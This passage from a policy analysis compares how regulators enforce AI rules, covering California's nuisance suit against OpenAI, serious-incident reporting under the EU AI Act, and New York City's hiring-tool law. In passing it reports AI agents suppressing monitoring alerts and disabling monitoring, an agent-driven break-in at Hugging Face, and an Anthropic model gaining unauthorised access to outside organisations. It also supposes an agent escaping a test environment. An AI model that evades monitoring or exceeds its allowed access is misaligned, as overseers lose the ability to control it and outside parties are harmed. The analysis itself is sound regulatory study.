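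Relying on nuisance law brings uncertainty, because courts have disagreed about how far it reaches beyond traditional uses such as pollution and blocked roads. A group of California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint and settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. OpenAI can argue that the break-in harmed one company and not the public. According to Boone, Bonta's answer is that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The case may depend largely on whether that kind of risk is enough to support a nuisance claim.

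Boone reports that Bonta cited, among the evidence, OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Transparency rules are meant to help enforcers in this way. But as with publishing a low impact ratio, the disclosure can be used against the company that made it, so other developers may decide to disclose less, or to promise less in the first place.

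The suit is evidence that an office used to suing large companies can act quickly against a frontier developer using its existing general legal powers. None of the reported claims rely on California's inventory of automated decision systems or its rules for risk scores.

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

OpenAI told European regulators about the July incident, and lawyers have since argued over whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that OpenAI had to report it.

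The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- somebody's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
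- serious harm to property or the environment

This works reasonably well for narrow tools. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women fits the third outcome, and a medical device that misses a stroke fits the first.

The break-in is harder to classify. Nobody was reported hurt, and it's doubtful that a platform for sharing models counts as critical infrastructure or that the disruption was irreversible. A lawyer could argue that the incident was reportable because it exposed personal data, which would bring in the right to privacy, or because it seriously harmed Hugging Face's property. Both arguments depend on the details of the damage. If an agent escaped a test environment but was caught before it touched anything, the incident would not fit any of the four outcomes, though the escape would be the most important fact for a regulator to know.

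The Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, but the final Act does not. The Commission wrote its definition for high-risk systems, before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers then used the narrower final version for both. So the concept carried over from narrow tools to frontier models, but it fits frontier models badly.

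The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly fills the gap. Under the code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. But the code is voluntary and cannot widen the duty in the Act, so a developer that follows it may be reporting more than the law requires.

By contrast, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have reported too much in July and too little later, or it may have been right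 both times. The number of reports the AI Office receives will therefore be a poor measure of the number of dangerous incidents. Counts of bias audits have the same problem, since some employers publish audits that the law may not require, and others withhold audits that it does require.

The AI Office could act without settling the definition, because it can ask a provider for information whether or not an incident was reportable. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews reporting that the office sent requests to both companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests addressed security, external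 evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also contest the Act's reach over these incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. Even so, the AI Office had sent requests to two of the leading developers less than eleven weeks after its enforcement powers began, while New York City's department, which has subpoena powers, spent two years mostly waiting for complaints.

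### Why the comparison favors frontier regulators

A regulator can watch a few large developers much more easily than thousands of employers. If the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit divided their time equally among six developers, each would have six people watching it. New York City would need 6,000 inspectors to give the same attention to 1,000 employers with automated hiring tools.

The harms also differ in visibility. A break-in at a well-known company makes headlines, while an applicant who loses an interview to a biased score usually gets a polite rejection. In Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), two employment lawyers note that violations of the hiring law often surface only in structured reviews. California's attorney general also has far more lawyers and broader powers than the city department that enforces the hiring law, which received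 no extra money for the task.

Frontier enforcement so far has also followed incidents that the companies disclosed, so it doesn't show how regulators would handle one that a developer kept quiet. It has produced no final judgment. New York City's record covers more than three years and includes an outside audit, but nobody has yet done a similar audit of the frontier offices. One done in 2028 might find unread reports and unused workbooks there too.

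Some of the difference in numbers comes from lawmakers' choices. Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, and Local Law 144 places no duties on the vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. A state law aimed at vendors would have given its enforcers far fewer companies to watch. Laws covering general-purpose models can also apply to many companies. From October 2027, Connecticut will require every employer that uses a language model as a substantial factor in hiring to notify applicants. The state's attorney general will then have to monitor many employers, as New York City does, and language models are even easier to use unnoticed than the tools the city regulates.
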